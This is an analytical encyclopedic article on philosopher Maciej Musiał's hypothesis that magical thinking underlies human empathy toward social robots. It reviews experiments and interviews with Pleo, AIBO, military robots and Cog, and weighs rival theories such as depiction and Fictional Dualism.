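# Maciej Musiał on magical thinking and empathy towards robots

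## Why people feel for robots they know to be machines

Maciej Musiał is a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, who writes about new technologies and modern Western culture. In 2016 Musiał hypothesised that magical thinking is involved when people empathise with robots, and the 2019 book *Enchanting Robots* made this hypothesis part of a wider account of modern Western culture.

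The hypothesis is meant to explain a puzzle about social robots, which are physical robots built to communicate and interact with people socially. According to *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots*, most people are fully aware that such a machine is not alive and feels nothing, yet they often treat it as if it were alive. In a project description for the NCN, Poland's state funder of basic research, Musiał mentions soldiers who held a funeral for a mine-clearing robot and owners of robot vacuum cleaners who felt guilty for overworking them. To "animate" a robot is to treat it as alive or as having feelings, whether or not one believes this is true. The evidence that people do this comes from very different kinds of study, and it does not all show the same thing.

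### Four cases

Pleo is a toy baby dinosaur with rubbery skin, big eyes and sensors for touch and tilt. When someone lifts it by the tail, it squirms and whimpers. In early 2013 Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Hannes Gassert, one of the organisers of the Lift conference in Geneva, ran a workshop with it. Darling (2021) recalls in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* that about 30 participants worked in five groups, each with its own Pleo. The groups played with the robots, named them and dressed them up for a fashion show. After a coffee break the hosts announced that the Pleos had tried to escape and needed a beating. People protested, or tapped the toys softly on the back. One participant took out her robot's batteries and explained, a little sheepishly, that she wanted to spare it the pain.

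Then Darling and Gassert uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, but nobody would use them on the robots. The hosts offered to spare a group's Pleo if one of its members smashed another group's. A woman picked up the hammer, stopped in mid-swing, petted the robot and gave up. A man struck his own group's Pleo with the hatchet only after the hosts threatened to destroy every Pleo in the room. In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that the robot was an unfeeling machine, and most thought legal protection for robots was ridiculous.

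Darling says the workshop was not science. Accounts of it also differ in some details, such as the number of groups, which Darling put at four in a statement published in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013). Retellings mention a meaningful silence after the blow, whereas Darling remembers a pause that Gassert turned into a black-humour moment of silence for the fallen. People giggled throughout, and as they had just applauded a dinosaur fashion show, they may simply have been playing along. Still, the hosts had assured everyone that damage to the toys did not matter, so thrift does not explain the refusals well.

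Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) reported a later experiment with proper controls in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They asked 101 people to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet, and timed their hesitation. Some participants first read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly and liked to play; others read about its past adventures around the laboratory; the rest read nothing. Mean hesitation was 3.5 seconds without a story, 5.4 seconds with the description of Frank and 6.1 seconds with the history. Whether the robot moved made no significant difference overall. People who scored high on a standard questionnaire measuring empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.4 seconds on average, against 3.6 for low scorers, which makes it harder to attribute the delay to a dislike of breaking valuable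 things. But the story effect was clear only for robots that lay still, and a pause of a few seconds is weak evidence of empathy.

For *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about the robots they steer towards explosives by remote control. They insisted that the robots were tools, yet many had named them, with names such as Elly, Fido and Danielle, though nobody had asked them to pretend anything. One man described a sense of loss when a robot blew up, but immediately added that it came nowhere near seeing a friend wounded. Another described his anger at losing the equipment and his relief that the bomb had not hit the crew, then said, "Poor little fella." In Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals*, Carpenter adds that some soldiers said they had held a funeral for a robot.

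*A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots* makes a stronger claim, citing a 2016 work by Carpenter, that soldiers may refuse orders that would damage a robot, even when refusing endangers people. In Carpenter's dissertation, however, interviewees said that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions, and one sergeant called losing the robot much better than losing a human being. They may have wanted to sound professional, but nothing in these interviews suggests that anyone put a robot before a comrade.

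Not all of the operators' attachment came from treating the robot as alive. Some spoke of it as a mascot or a humanlike companion, but others spoke of it as part of themselves, and a man who calls the robot "an extension of my hands" is not treating it as a separate living thing. Operators also had practical reasons to regret losing a robot, because they had spent months learning its quirks and because without a robot someone might have to walk up to the bomb.

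In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues observed 80 children, from just under three to just over six years old, as they played with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. The researchers asked every child whether each toy was alive or could die. They also asked half the children about each toy's body and mind, and the other half about friendship and whether it was all right to hit the toy or leave it alone for a week. The table gives the average share of children who attributed each kind of property to the toys.

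| Property | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive | 25% | 20% |
| Biological properties | 46% | 48% |
| Mental states | 66% | 64% |
| Social rapport | 76% | 82% |
| Moral standing | 63% | 67% |

The children gave much the same answers about the plush toy as about AIBO. This weakens the comparison with the adult puzzle that the AIBO column suggests, where far more children granted the robot a mind than granted it life. But the children treated the two toys differently. They startled or backed away from AIBO 143 times and from the stuffed dog once. They tried to get a response out of AIBO 683 times, against 180 for the stuffed dog. They handled the stuffed dog roughly more often (184 times against 39), and far more often moved it about or gave it a voice, like a puppet (207 against 20). Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the children were doing something other than ordinary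 make-believe with AIBO. That is plausible, although a machine that suddenly stands up may startle even a child who knows it is only a machine.

Verbal answers are an unreliable guide to what people believe about robots. Kahn and colleagues suspect that "alive or not alive?" is a bad question, like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, note that people say Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing that he exists, and that "the robot is happy" may likewise be shorthand. Melson, Kahn and colleagues later compared AIBO with a real dog. According to The Psychologist's summary, the children were no more likely to approve of hitting AIBO than of hitting the dog, and older children tended to see the robot as less real. This result is also ambiguous, since a child can object to hitting an expensive toy without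 considering its feelings. Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009), who drew three AIBO studies together in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, found the evidence on moral standing difficult to interpret.

Explaining how a robot works may do little to stop children from seeing it as alive, which suggests that they don't do so merely out of ignorance. In the summer of 2001, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced sixty children to two robots at MIT, a study they describe in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*. Cog was a humanoid torso that copied arm movements, and Kismet was a robotic head that babbled and changed its expression. Most of the children decided the robots were "sort of alive". Thirty of them played with Cog and then had a lesson from Brian Scassellati, its chief developer, who explained how it processed information, showed them what its cameras picked up and let them control it from a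 computer. The researchers had expected the lesson to change the children's sense that Cog was sentient, but it had "very little visible effect".

Blair, aged nine, had said that Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After she had moved it herself, she said that it felt more alive, perhaps because she had been the one to move it. Turkle and colleagues compare the lesson to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses, which is true and possibly interesting but beside the point. They call the work exploratory and present it mainly through portraits of single children, so it cannot show how common Blair's reaction is. Her case does show that a belief in a robot's life can survive a lesson in mechanics. The adults with the Pleos in the Geneva workshop, by contrast, denied that the robots could feel but flinched anyway, which shows that people can act as if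 a robot were alive without professing to believe it.

### Empathy, animism, anthropomorphism, magical thinking

Discussions of these cases use four terms that writers often fail to distinguish. Empathy, the first, has hundreds of definitions. In *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, Malinowska (2021) offers one with five conditions. A person empathises when: (1) she is in some emotional, bodily and cognitive state; (2) the emotional or bodily part of it is like the other's state in kind, though not necessarily in strength; (3) it was caused by observing, imagining or inferring the other's state; (4) she is trying to understand the other's state; and (5) she knows that the other is the source of her own.

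The second condition is hard to meet with robots, because a dangling Pleo feels no distress that an observer's distress could resemble. Some researchers therefore call empathy with robots an illusion or a kind of imagining. Malinowska instead requires only that the observer's state resemble the one the robot's behaviour expresses. She points out that psychologists already accept this when they study empathy using photographs of actors posing emotions they don't feel. Darling and colleagues use a looser definition of empathy, the ability to experience and understand what others feel.

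Animism means attributing life or spirit to things that modern science counts as inanimate. Anthropomorphism means attributing human features, emotions or mental states to things or animals. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. An owner who thinks the family dog feels ashamed is anthropomorphising it, but this isn't animism, because the dog is alive. A child who thinks a robot is alive in the way a beetle is alive shows animism without attributing human qualities to the robot.

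Magical thinking is the broadest of these notions. It blurs distinctions that modern rational thought makes, such as those between thing and person or real and unreal. Animism is one form of it. Another is confusing an image with its subject, as when someone feels that stabbing a photograph might hurt the person in it, without believing that the photograph is alive.

Empathy differs from all three because it is a response to another, not a view about what the other is. It can be absent even when animation is strong. A twelve-year-old in the MIT study, annoyed that Kismet would not answer, ordered it to speak and forced a pen into its mouth. He treated the robot as someone who could obey but showed it little sympathy.

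### Magical thinking in Piaget and Lévy-Bruhl

The idea that such thinking marks an early stage in the development of a person or a society predates robots. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the classic account for children in *The Child's Conception of the World*, first published in French in 1926. Young children told him, for example, that the moon follows them when they go for a walk, as though it meant to come along. Piaget held that children gradually outgrow this. In Turkle and colleagues' summary of the later steps, children come to count anything that moves by itself as alive, and eventually count only the motions of breathing and metabolism as signs of life. Blair started from Piaget's criterion of self-movement and dropped it as soon as it counted against Cog. Turkle and colleagues think that children now judge such machines less by how the machines move than by whether the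 children feel they have a relationship with them.

The corresponding figure for non-industrial societies is the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. His 1910 book, known in English as *How Natives Think*, emphasized a report that the Bororo of Brazil said they were red parrots. He thought they meant this literally and saw no contradiction in being both men and parrots. He called this kind of identity "participation" and the mentality behind it "prelogical". In notebooks published after his death, he abandoned the idea of a separate prelogical mentality and argued that participation is present in every human mind but easier to observe in some societies than in others. This later view is much easier to apply to conference-goers in Geneva, though it still fits them only loosely. On his reading, the Bororo asserted both halves of the contradiction, whereas Darling's participants asserted one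 half and acted out the other.

By 2016, researchers had proposed both biological and cultural explanations for such behaviour. The biological explanations draw on evolution. Zlotowski and colleagues report the argument that early humans who readily saw faces and bodies in ambiguous shapes were better at avoiding predators and finding allies, and that robots now trigger the same tendency. Cultural explanations look to beliefs, values and history. Scholars of Japan, for instance, had attributed the country's warmth towards robots to Shinto, a religion in which spirits inhabit everything. In his description for the NCN, Musiał presents both kinds of explanation and identifies magical thinking as the cultural factor to look for in the West.

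## The 2016 argument from empathy to magical thinking

Musiał presented the hypothesis on 21 October 2016, in a half-hour talk at Aarhus University in Denmark. The conference programme, Robo-Philosophy 2016 (2016), lists the talk, "Magical Thinking and Empathy Towards Robots", in a session on the perception of social robots. The paper then appeared in the proceedings, *What Social Robots Can and Should Do*. According to the preface, *Robophilosophy 2016 / TRANSOR 2016*, the conference was the largest event so far to approach human-robot interaction mainly from the humanities, with 13 plenary talks and about 70 others. Musiał was among the many contributors who argued that research on human-robot interaction should draw on more disciplines.

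In the abstract, Musiał notes that much research explains empathy towards robots by biological features of the human brain, and proposes to look at cultural features instead. In the project description for NCN, Musiał calls both kinds of explanation possible and doesn't argue that the biological one is wrong. Karolina Zawieska, who spoke in the same session, similarly complained that robotics research often pictures users as organisms that respond automatically to humanlike cues, when they actually give meaning to what they see.

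### The steps

The argument below follows Musiał's abstract, but its numbering and wording are a reconstruction.

1. People tend to develop empathetic attitudes towards robots.
2. Nobody can empathise with a robot without animating it.
3. Animating inanimate things is one of the main features of magical thinking.
4. So magical thinking is involved when people empathise with robots.

The woman in Geneva who removed her Pleo's batteries to spare it pain was concerned for the robot (step 1). Only something that can feel can be spared pain, so she treated the toy as able to feel (step 2). Piaget's children treated the moon the same way (step 3), so her act involved magical thinking (step 4). This holds even if she never believed that Pleo was alive.

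Musiał offers the conclusion as a hypothesis and says only that magical thinking is "involved", so brain mechanisms, design and loneliness may also contribute. Even this cautious conclusion does not strictly follow from the first three steps. Fever is a main feature of malaria, but most people with a fever have something else. According to the abstract in the Robo-Philosophy 2016 programme, Musiał also planned to examine whether empathy with robots shows further features of magical thinking, how magical thinking about robots differs from magical thinking in its usual settings, and what might cause it. The four steps are therefore best read as initial support for the hypothesis, which becomes more likely with each further feature that fits.

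### Is it empathy?

*Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which adults watched one of two videos of the toy robot Pleo. In one, a man fed and stroked it, and in the other he punched it, choked it and banged its head on a table. Viewers of the second video were more aroused, and afterwards reported more pity for Pleo and more anger at the man. Musiał makes a stronger claim in the description for NCN, which cites experiments at MIT as showing that empathy towards robots is comparable to empathy towards human beings. The mallet experiment by Darling and colleagues could not have shown this, because it had no human victim for comparison.

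Pity is also not quite the same as empathy. In *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022), Quick complained that researchers often measure one and report the other. One team asked viewers how sorry they felt for a robot and treated the answers as a measure of empathy, but the viewers' scores on a standard empathy questionnaire did not predict those answers. Quick thinks sympathy always contains some empathy, so this evidence still has some value, though it is less direct than it looks.

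Some of the reluctance to hit robots may involve neither empathy nor magical thinking. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, observes that people dislike seeing windows smashed even in a house about to be demolished, and a person who refuses to hit a robot might feel only that dislike. But Sweeney also notes that people can be attached to a wedding ring or a bicycle, and sad when it breaks, without empathising with it, and thinks empathy sets robots apart from other cherished objects. The woman with the batteries spoke of pain, which suggests she felt more than a dislike of seeing things broken.

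### Does empathy require animation?

Quick distinguishes three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone feels without feeling it oneself. Affective empathy also involves feeling something similar. The most basic kind, which Quick takes from the phenomenologists Edith Stein and Max Scheler, needs no inference, as when one sees a man crying and directly perceives that he is sad. Quick argues that the other two depend on this one, because nobody can work out or share a thing's feelings without first grasping it as an "experiencing Other".

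If Quick is right, Musiał's second step holds for all three, but almost by definition, because grasping a robot as an experiencing other is nearly what "animating" it means. The step may fail on Malinowska's looser definition, since people can respond to the sadness a face or a robot expresses without thinking anyone is really sad.

There is some evidence that empathy and animation go together. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports that when people watched videos of robot abuse, they expressed more empathy and projected more feelings onto the robot the more humanlike it was. Other participants focused on the mechanics, and one of them reasoned that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". These responses are what one would expect if empathy depended on animation, but also if people felt for the robot first and credited it with feelings afterwards, or if they denied its pain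 to excuse their own indifference. Some of the emotion was also aimed at the attackers. One participant reported "Anger at the way people react to things that cannot fight back", which a person could feel without any view about what the robot experiences.

### Pity for characters

People also feel for beings that have never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* gives the example of Mercutio, who is killed in *Romeo and Juliet*. A spectator may feel strongly about his death but does not weep over the body or challenge his killer to a duel. Someone who reads the play at home may be just as moved without treating the book as alive. If people feel for robots in the same way, they may be able to empathise without treating any object as alive.

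Clark and Fischer argue that they do. On their account, a social robot is a depiction, like a statue, a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People can see the raw machinery, see it as a representation of something, and imagine the character it represents. With Pleo, the motors and rubber are the machinery, the features that stand for a baby dinosaur are the representation, and the baby dinosaur is the character. Viewers of the violent video pitied the dinosaur, and they could do so while knowing that motors feel nothing, just as a cinema audience can grieve for a bereaved mother while knowing that the actress has lost nobody.

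Clark and Fischer support this by pointing to how easily people switch between views of a robot. In one recorded scene, a robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. A woman raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and couldn't drink. A moment later she was talking to her companions in Danish while still looking at the robot, which would have been very rude in front of a person. Owners of the robot dog AIBO did something similar on an online forum. They wrote about the dog's moods and their love for it, but 75% of their postings also contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

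Sweeney reaches a similar view, called Fictional Dualism, by another route. Sweeney proposes that a robot is a mechanical object with a "fictional overlay", a character that people imagine and project onto the machine. A novelist creates most of a character for the reader, while a child creates nearly all of a teddy bear's character, since the bear contributes only its looks. Robots fall in between, because their movements and sounds suggest a character and the user fills in the rest. Someone who pities a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa has imagined that it has wishes and that the sofa is frustrating them. Sweeney adds that once the character and the object are intertwined in the imagination, separating them takes some effort.

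Emotions about fiction usually lead to little action, whereas the people in Geneva refused orders, protected their robots and took out batteries. Blatter and Weber-Guskar, two philosophers who commented on the depiction theory, made this objection. Clark and Fischer had imagined a woman named Amy who sees a forklift injure a man and rushes to help, but would feel no such urgency if it hit the humanoid robot Asimo. Blatter and Weber-Guskar replied that this was a guess about how Amy would behave, and that the recorded behaviour of people with robots suggests otherwise. They did not think this refuted the theory, since people might separate the machine from the character in thought but not in feeling, especially when the robot is in the room with them.

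In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) insist that an emotion is real whether or not its object is, and that real emotions sometimes lead to action. Clark says he shouts "Watch out!" at characters in television crime films. Shouting is very different from opening a toy and removing its batteries, but the comparison with film may itself be unfair to the theory. A spectator can't save Mercutio because nothing a spectator can do is part of the story. But a puppet or a robot is in the same room as its audience, so the audience can always do something within the pretence, as a child does when bandaging a doll. Removing a battery could also be part of the pretence, so the action alone doesn't show whether the woman was pretending.

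None of this weakens step 2 much. In both theories, people credit the robot's character with feelings, and Sweeney says that the imagined mental life becomes part of the robot in people's thinking, which already counts as animation. But it does weaken step 3. A child who bandages a doll in play, or an adult who enjoys a puppet show, can tell the real from the unreal, and magical thinking is supposed to blur that distinction. So if people animate robots by pretending, they are not engaging in magical thinking when they do it.

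### Is anyone deceived?

Some philosophers deny that people are under any illusion about robots, even a fleeting or unconscious one. They often cite a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, in which a circle and some triangles move about a screen. Most viewers spontaneously described the shapes as angry, afraid or jealous, but it is hard to believe that anyone thought a triangle was really afraid. So when people say that a robot is sad, their words are poor evidence that they believe it. Their emotional reactions are poor evidence too. Friends who tease someone for crying over a film think she got carried away, not that she mistook the heroine for a real person.

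Some of these sceptics also reject the idea that people are pretending. A child has to make an effort to imagine that an expressionless doll is sad, whereas people effortlessly see distress in a robot that writhes and cries. On this view, the distress is part of the robot's appearance, as it is in the face of a weeping statue, and people respond to it without believing or pretending that the robot feels it.

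The sceptics ask for better evidence of false belief but do not claim to have disproved it. This is a serious challenge to writers who warn that robots trick their users. Musiał's argument is less vulnerable, since "animating" a robot need not include believing that it feels. But it still requires some kind of confusion. If the woman with the batteries was moved by what she saw but was neither mistaken nor confused, calling her state magical adds nothing.

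Musiał's best reply draws on the idea of syncretism from the 2019 book. Smith's (2019) review, also titled *Enchanting Robots*, describes syncretism as a state of "non-alternativity", in which a person draws no distinction between self and non-self or between the real and the unreal. Musiał uses it to explain how people can empathise with robots and think of them as in some way alive. Both the depiction theory and Fictional Dualism appeared later, so applying syncretism to them is a reconstruction. Pretending that a toy is in pain requires keeping in mind that it is not, and believing that it is in pain requires dropping that thought. A person in a syncretic state does neither, because the question of whether the pain is real has not come up. On this reading, the woman in Geneva acted before she distinguished real pain from unreal pain, and was sheepish afterwards, when she did.

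This reply has the advantage of allowing for confusion without false belief. It fits the children at MIT who settled on "sort of alive" for Cog and Kismet. It fits the Danish woman with the glass of water less well, since she seems to have known throughout how much courtesy a machine was owed. People absorbed in a film don't ask whether the events are real either, so absorption might explain the Geneva case equally well. Clark and Fischer even allow for perceptual illusions that people feel to be true while knowing that they are false, such as the impression that a robot's voice comes from its mouth when the loudspeaker is in its chest. The two sides differ little here. To test between them, someone would have to interrupt people while they hesitate, rather than wait for the discussion afterwards as the hosts did in Geneva, and find out how readily they can tell the toy from the character.

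### An explanation or a new name?

Musiał's hypothesis that people animate robots because they think magically can look circular. If "magical thinking" partly means animating things, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that people animate robots because they animate things. Molière mocked this kind of explanation by having a medical candidate say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

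One way to avoid this problem is to read "involved" literally, so that the hypothesis classifies the behaviour without making a claim about its cause. A classification can be informative, as when biologists grouped whales with mammals, but only if members of the group share other properties. Whether this one is informative again depends on the further features that Musiał set out to look for. If magical thinking is a cluster of habits, then people who treat robots as animate should show some of the others too, such as confusing an image with its subject or losing track of the boundary between themselves and other things.

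The bomb-disposal operators who spoke of their robot as part of themselves are evidence against animation, but their remarks might support a theory built on syncretism, because they blur the line between self and non-self. This reading is again a reconstruction and should not be given much weight, since a practised driver may say the same about a car. It does show that the hypothesis can lead to expectations beyond the fact it was meant to explain, unlike the claim that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

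The likeness to children's thinking raises a separate problem, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Piaget's children meant it when they told him that the moon followed them, but the adults in Geneva sincerely denied that Pleo could feel. Unlike the moon, Pleo was designed with big eyes and a whimper, which very likely affect even people who don't think magically. Musiał's list of typical magical thinkers also groups children with members of "primitive" societies (the quotation marks are Musiał's) and people with mental disorders. These groups may not share a way of thinking with one another, let alone with conference-goers. Musiał does promise in the abstract to address differences between magical thinking about robots and magical thinking in its typical settings, and so was not assuming that they were identical.

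Research on adults gives the comparison some support. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* cites experiments by the developmental psychologist Eugene Subbotsky, who found magical thinking in the everyday experience of many Western adults who explicitly denied it. If he is right, the gap in Geneva between what participants said and what they did is not unusual for magical thinking, and their denials do not rule it out. Subbotsky's work shows that adults can think magically, but a further study would be needed to show that they do so when they pity a robot.

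The same article raises a difficulty for Musiał's initial contrast between brain and culture. Cognitive scientists of religion explain magical thinking by biology, so it does not belong to culture alone. Magical thinking might simply be an evolved readiness to see minds everywhere, in which case Musiał's hypothesis would be true but would add little to the explanation it was meant to supplement. The article answers that biology explains where a tendency comes from, while culture and history explain why it is more common in some groups than in others. To provide a cultural and historical explanation, the hypothesis has to cover who animates robots most, and why.

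Musiał's description for NCN contains the beginnings of such a claim. Robots are products of science, which Musiał calls the most sophisticated result of rational thinking, so the return of magical thinking in people's dealings with them is surprising. Musiał suggests that Western people may have become so rational that they are growing more like robots themselves, and that magical thinking may be their attempt to get back something they left behind. Researchers could look for this cause independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. It implies, for instance, that people whose lives leave the least room for anything but calculation should be the most ready to animate a machine. Musiał puts the idea forward with a "maybe" and cites no data for it. Musiał answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether the return of magical thinking is then a symptom of regression.

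## Irrational or acceptable? Musiał's answer in the 2019 book and after

Musiał gave a fuller answer in his 2019 book, *Enchanting Robots*, which uses "enchant" in two senses. Robots enchant people by charming them, so much that some people see a robot as a possible partner, and people enchant robots by thinking about them magically. According to the publisher's description, robots can charm people because people think about them magically. For example, a care robot that asks its owner how she slept will comfort her only if she hears concern in the question and not just a recording. The publisher also describes both processes as part of a "re-enchantment" of the modern world.

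Musiał also argues that people have become disenchanted with one another. They increasingly see humans as troublesome and nothing special, while robots seem to have all the good human qualities and none of the flaws. Disappointment with people would not be enough to make someone want a robot partner, since a lonely person who is tired of arguments could get a pet instead. A robot appeals as a partner only if it seems patient or affectionate, and someone who sees it that way has already begun to animate it.

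### Treating a robot as alive while knowing better

Musiał uses "magic" to mean a way of thinking, not spells and rituals. In *Magia awatarów* ("The magic of avatars"), he takes this concept from a school of philosophers in Poznań and applies it to the virtual world Second Life. Syncretism appears there too, so the idea has uses beyond robots.

According to Smith's summary of the book, a person in the syncretic state of "non-alternativity" draws no line between the real and the unreal. It is not obvious how someone in that state could still know that a robot is not alive. *Etyczny behawioryzm i zwrot relacyjny jako dwa przejawy antyantropocentryzmu* (Musiał 2024), a Polish article on the moral status of robots, describes another side of syncretism that helps explain this. In magical thinking, emotion, action and intellect are intertwined, an idea Musiał takes from Lévy-Bruhl. Suppose a woman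 pulls her robot vacuum cleaner out from under the sofa and says "poor thing". She could explain at any moment that the machine feels nothing, but she isn't using that knowledge while she tugs at it, so nothing contradicts her pity. This example is a reconstruction that combines Smith's summary with the later article.

The account has more trouble with people who hesitate while thinking about what the robot is. Someone who says "I know it's only a machine, but I can't hit it" has already drawn the distinction that non-alternativity rules out. Musiał could answer that syncretism comes in degrees, and that this person still doesn't draw the distinction in her feelings, though she does in her thinking. But then her intellect and emotions are no longer intertwined, and it is hard to say what makes her state syncretic. Musiał also doesn't confine magical thinking to unguarded moments. The book's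 table of contents lists one section on magical thinking in interactions with robots and another on magical thinking in reflections about them.

### Is it primitive, and is it false?

According to Smith, Musiał wants to dispel the idea that magical thinking is merely primitive or childlike, regressive and irrational. Subbotsky's experiments give Musiał's position some support. In one, which Subbotsky describes in *The Ghost in the Machine*, British students and graduates watched an experimenter cast a magic spell on an apparently empty box. A plastic card inside it then turned out to be badly damaged. The experimenter proposed repeating the spell, with some participants' driving licences at risk and other participants' hands. Only 12% refused when their licence was at risk, but 50% refused when it was their hand, admitting that the spell might really injure them.

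Subbotsky and a colleague repeated the experiment with adults in rural central Mexico who had little formal education. Most of them showed a belief in magic in both conditions, in both words and actions. When hands were at risk, the British participants still talked less magically than the Mexicans, but the two groups' actions no longer differed significantly. This counts against the old view that magical thinking belongs to other, less modern people.

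The experiment is weaker evidence that the British participants believed in magic. Subbotsky (2004) reports in *Magical thinking in judgments of causation* that adults who saw a similar effect four times still put it down to a trick or an illusion. Someone who suspects a trick also has a good reason to keep her hand out of the box, because whatever wrecked the card might hurt her too. The participants' own explanations count against this reading, but a frightened person may not explain her fear accurately. Subbotsky goes too far in concluding that everyone believes in magic and that people differ only in how deeply they have buried the belief. Half of the participants let the spell go ahead with their own hand at risk, and if their calm is taken only as a sign of strong defences, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

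The anthropologist Pascal Boyer raises a more general objection in Cognition and Culture's *Do people ever engage in "magical thinking"?*. People prefer to drink from a glass labelled "H2O" than from one labelled "vomit", even when they have watched someone fill both from the same pitcher. Boyer thinks the word "vomit" sets off a mental system that detects threats. The systems that track where the water came from give no reason to prefer either glass, so even a slight aversion decides the choice. No part of the mind has to believe that anything is wrong with the water. If people later say that the glass contained bad magic, Boyer thinks they are interpreting a choice they have already made.

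The same explanation could apply to a robot. A whimper sets off whatever system responds to distress, and since nothing important depends on hitting the robot, the person puts down the hammer. Boyer agrees with Musiał that there is no separate primitive mentality, but his reason is that such choices don't require magical thinking in any society, industrial or not. Musiał can accept that no belief is involved, since animating a robot doesn't require one. It is harder to answer Boyer's suggestion that ordinary systems for detecting threats and distress are enough to explain such choices.

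Magical thinking may produce false thoughts even if it is not primitive. Subbotsky distinguishes magical thinking, which people commonly treat as a play of the imagination, from belief in magic, which implies real effects in the world. Imagining that a toy dinosaur suffers is no more false than imagining a dragon, but believing that it suffers is a mistake if the toy feels nothing. Musiał's defence works best for people who treat robots as alive without believing that they are. It offers less to people who do believe it, because a belief can be normal among educated adults and still be wrong.

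### Is it useful?

Musiał's view is clearest on usefulness. Smith reports that in the book Musiał rejects the contrast between "progressive and useful" rational thought and "primitive and useless" magical thought. Musiał thinks rational thought is less universally useful than people suppose and tends to lead them to treat others as objects and to exploit people, other living things and the environment. This criticism applies more to how people have used reason than to reason itself, since they have also used careful reasoning to find out which animals feel pain.

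Musiał has a more specific account of what magical thinking is for. According to *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations*, which Musiał's own research grant funded, Musiał sees its increased presence as a response to a growing lack of understanding, security and meaning. The background is the German sociologist Max Weber's claim, in the lecture "Science as a Vocation" (published in 1919), that the modern world is disenchanted. Weber meant that people no longer think they need to plead with spirits, because "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". In practice, most people can't explain how their phone works, and they may find it easier to deal with a machine they think of as being in a bad mood than with one they don't understand. A robot that seems glad to see its owner might similarly offer some security, and perhaps a sense of mattering to someone.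 These examples are reconstructions of how the theory could apply to a household robot.

Subbotsky likewise thinks that magic helps people fight the fear of death and find meaning in life, but his experiments give a more mixed picture. In one, English children aged four and six watched scenes from a Harry Potter film, either full of magic or with the same characters but no magic. Those who saw the magic scored higher on most of the creativity tests afterwards, and a second experiment with children aged six and eight had the same result. These experiments suggest that magical stories can stimulate children, but they don't show that adults benefit from thinking magically about a machine.

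In another experiment, by contrast, Subbotsky offered British students a spell that was supposed to make them more satisfied with their lives. About 30% declined. Two weeks later, those who had accepted rated their satisfaction lower than before, those who had declined rated it higher, and the ratings of a group that had received no offer had not changed. Subbotsky thinks the students who accepted were defending themselves against a magical influence they feared. Because the students chose whether to accept, the two groups may have differed from the start. In any case, the offer of magical help did not reliably comfort people. But the researchers offered the magic openly. Robots come with no such offer, so they might not trigger the defences Subbotsky describes.

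A belief's usefulness also doesn't show whether it is true. An old man who believes that his robot misses him may feel less lonely for years. But if he refuses an invitation from his daughter because he doesn't want to leave the robot alone, he loses time with her because of a mistaken belief. The benefit depends on how far he acts on the belief. Musiał rejects the contrast between useful reason and useless magic, which doesn't answer this objection. It doesn't have to, since magical thinking can be useful without being reliable.

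### Did the magic ever leave?

The word "re-enchantment" implies that the world lost its magic. In *The Myth of Disenchantment*, Jason Josephson-Storm argues that the story that modern people stopped believing in spirits, myths and magic is wrong as a broad history of culture, and that attempts to suppress magic have failed more often than they have succeeded. If so, people who talk to their vacuum cleaners are doing what people have always done, and their behavior can be explained without an earlier loss of magic.

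Musiał's position partly allows for this. In Smith's summary, Musiał calls disenchantment an incomplete project and holds that magic never wholly disappeared from the West. Musiał also draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh to argue that rational and romantic attitudes to technology are "two sides of the same modern coin". But the idea that magical thinking compensates for a loss also requires magical thinking to have increased because life became more rational.

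The evidence that magical thinking has increased is weak. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* mentions William Stahl, who found that many articles about computers in *Time* magazine used the vocabulary of magic, and Stef Aupers, who found animism among information technology experts. These findings show that magic and technology coexist in modern societies, but not that people think more magically than they used to. A journalist who calls a programmer a wizard may just want a lively word. Subbotsky's experiments fit Josephson-Storm's view at least as well as Musiał's, because Subbotsky holds that magical beliefs became hidden and have remained so.

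Smith also quotes Musiał as saying that re-enchantment "belongs to human nature". This helps explain why magical thinking persists in a scientific culture, but it weakens the historical explanation. If people are disposed to think magically whatever their circumstances, a lack of meaning in modern life could at most explain why they do so more often, or why they now do so with robots. Musiał's defence of magical thinking as neither primitive nor useless does not depend on this history, so it would be unaffected if Josephson-Storm were right.

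### Should people welcome close ties with robots?

Musiał takes no side on this question. Smith says that Musiał aims in the book to understand how close relationships with robots are possible, not to argue for or against them. Musiał weighs the views of enthusiasts, who expect robots to relieve loneliness and provide care, against those of sceptics, who fear that people who get used to robots will treat other people as objects. He closes by asking readers to consider which futures they want, which they wish to avoid, and where the future may take them regardless.

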